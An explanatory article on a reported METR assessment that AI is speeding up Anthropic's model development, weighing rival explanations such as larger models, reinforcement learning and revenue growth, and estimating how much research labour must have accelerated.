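METR's figure is a rate of progress per year, so the gaps between generations could have stayed the same size. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic used to release a model every six months and now releases one every three, each model would improve on the last by about seven points in both periods. The acceleration would then come from shorter generation times. Because AECI, like Elo, has no natural zero, we can compare the sizes of these steps but can't say what percentage improvement each represents.

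METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2, it would be 1.2 without AI's help. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. So Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as it used to even though AI hasn't yet doubled its speed.

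METR reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks, which would be the most useful material for deciding whether one generation's improvements make the next one's easier. METR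 says that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the work, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

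The estimate rose as newer models arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own documents of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 for a later Haiku model. Adding the latest internal models gives METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could instead reflect one sudden jump with Mythos, with Anthropic otherwise continuing at its old pace.

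### Bigger models, new training and more money

Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus series, which would easily explain a jump. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was only about one point above it. If AI's help with development fully explained the jump, we might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too.

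But a single jump doesn't fit the later data. When dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for a jump at Mythos, the trend after it was still about 1.63 times as steep as before. So a larger model can explain some of the acceleration, but apparently not most of it. The analysis is informal and has few data points, and several of them come from early versions of models that appear again later.

METR is confident that the amount of computing used in training didn't start growing faster. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that Anthropic spent more. But a steady rise in computing might still bring a sudden gain when a company first trains a model large enough for some method to work well.

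Faster growth in revenue, which pays for chips, could also speed up progress. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. If METR is right about training computing, revenue growth had not yet sped up progress in this way at Anthropic by October 2026. Some of the money already goes on AI labour, and Udinmwen reports that coding agents can cost as much as $23,000 a day for a single researcher. Each improvement may therefore take much more machine work, even if it now takes less human work.

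A stronger rival explanation is a change in training methods. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in words before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, including time horizons. A separate trend for reasoning models fitted the data best. It started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

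In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still receives new comments, nostalgebraist (2024) uses this history to question METR's account. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody attributed this to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and then progressed at a roughly steady rate. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

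This would also explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since a company that is catching up improves faster than the field as a whole. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% refers to the current pace, about a year later, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI has since become the main cause. The timing is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, so the argument requires a delay of several months between adopting the method and getting its full benefit.

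Any speed-up from reinforcement learning should also fade as it takes up more of the computing used to train a model. *METR Time Horizons*, which calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's computing, a company can use ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. When it uses half, ten times as much raises the total 5.5-fold. Genewein and colleagues reported that by 2026 the later stages of training had begun to use more computing than pretraining. If progress stays fast even so, that will be evidence that AI's help is the cause. If the pace levels off or drops, nostalgebraist's account will look more likely. A single change of slope doesn't show a feedback loop strong enough to drive an intelligence explosion, which should make the trend keep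 getting steeper.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

AI speeds up only some of what makes a model better, so to double overall progress it must speed up research by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the necessary factor in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.) Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because progress may not quite have doubled and AI may not be the only cause.

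Researchers also need computing for experiments to discover better algorithms. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. When progress is fast, ideas also become harder to find sooner, so Cotra's estimate for the present rises to perhaps 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days to work in each day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

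The result depends heavily on labour's share of the contribution. If that share is only about a third, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies, we have to cube the speed-up in algorithms instead of squaring it, and labour must have become 8 to 27 times as productive, even before we allow for new ideas getting harder to find. Readers who find those numbers too high to believe have a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration, while those who accept them have to explain how AI could help that much when it still can't do the most important parts of model training by itself.

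Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

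Whether progress compounds is a separate question from how fast it is now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson concluded from the METR report that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. He changed his mind less about the other two.

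On the second link, Davidson argues that a doubled pace already rules out the strongest claims about computing as a bottleneck. In most cases, Cotra's calculation requires research output to more than double, which an elasticity of 0.5 would not allow. An elasticity of 0.83, the bottom of Forethought's range, fits her numbers well. But the inference holds only if AI caused most of the speed-up. Davidson thinks that a shortage of computing may yet slow progress, and that the value of some algorithms may become apparent only in larger training runs. He regards the report as definite but not overwhelming evidence of accelerating progress, and says that it "still could go either way".

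The third link would be stronger if some of the recent progress came from AI research becoming easier, as happened with reinforcement learning. If AI's labour explains less of that progress, easier research has to explain more of it. But progress may not stay easy, and easier research gives each model no special advantage in building the next.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. The argument is based on figures that OpenAI released on 18 November. Since July, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has increased about tenfold, and the amount of code each contributor changes suggests, on a naive reading, an eightfold rise in productivity. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped rising.

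We would expect this if chip supply now limits OpenAI's research more than labour does, or if agents helped researchers choose better experiments or build larger ones without running more experiments. OpenAI had already cautioned in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.
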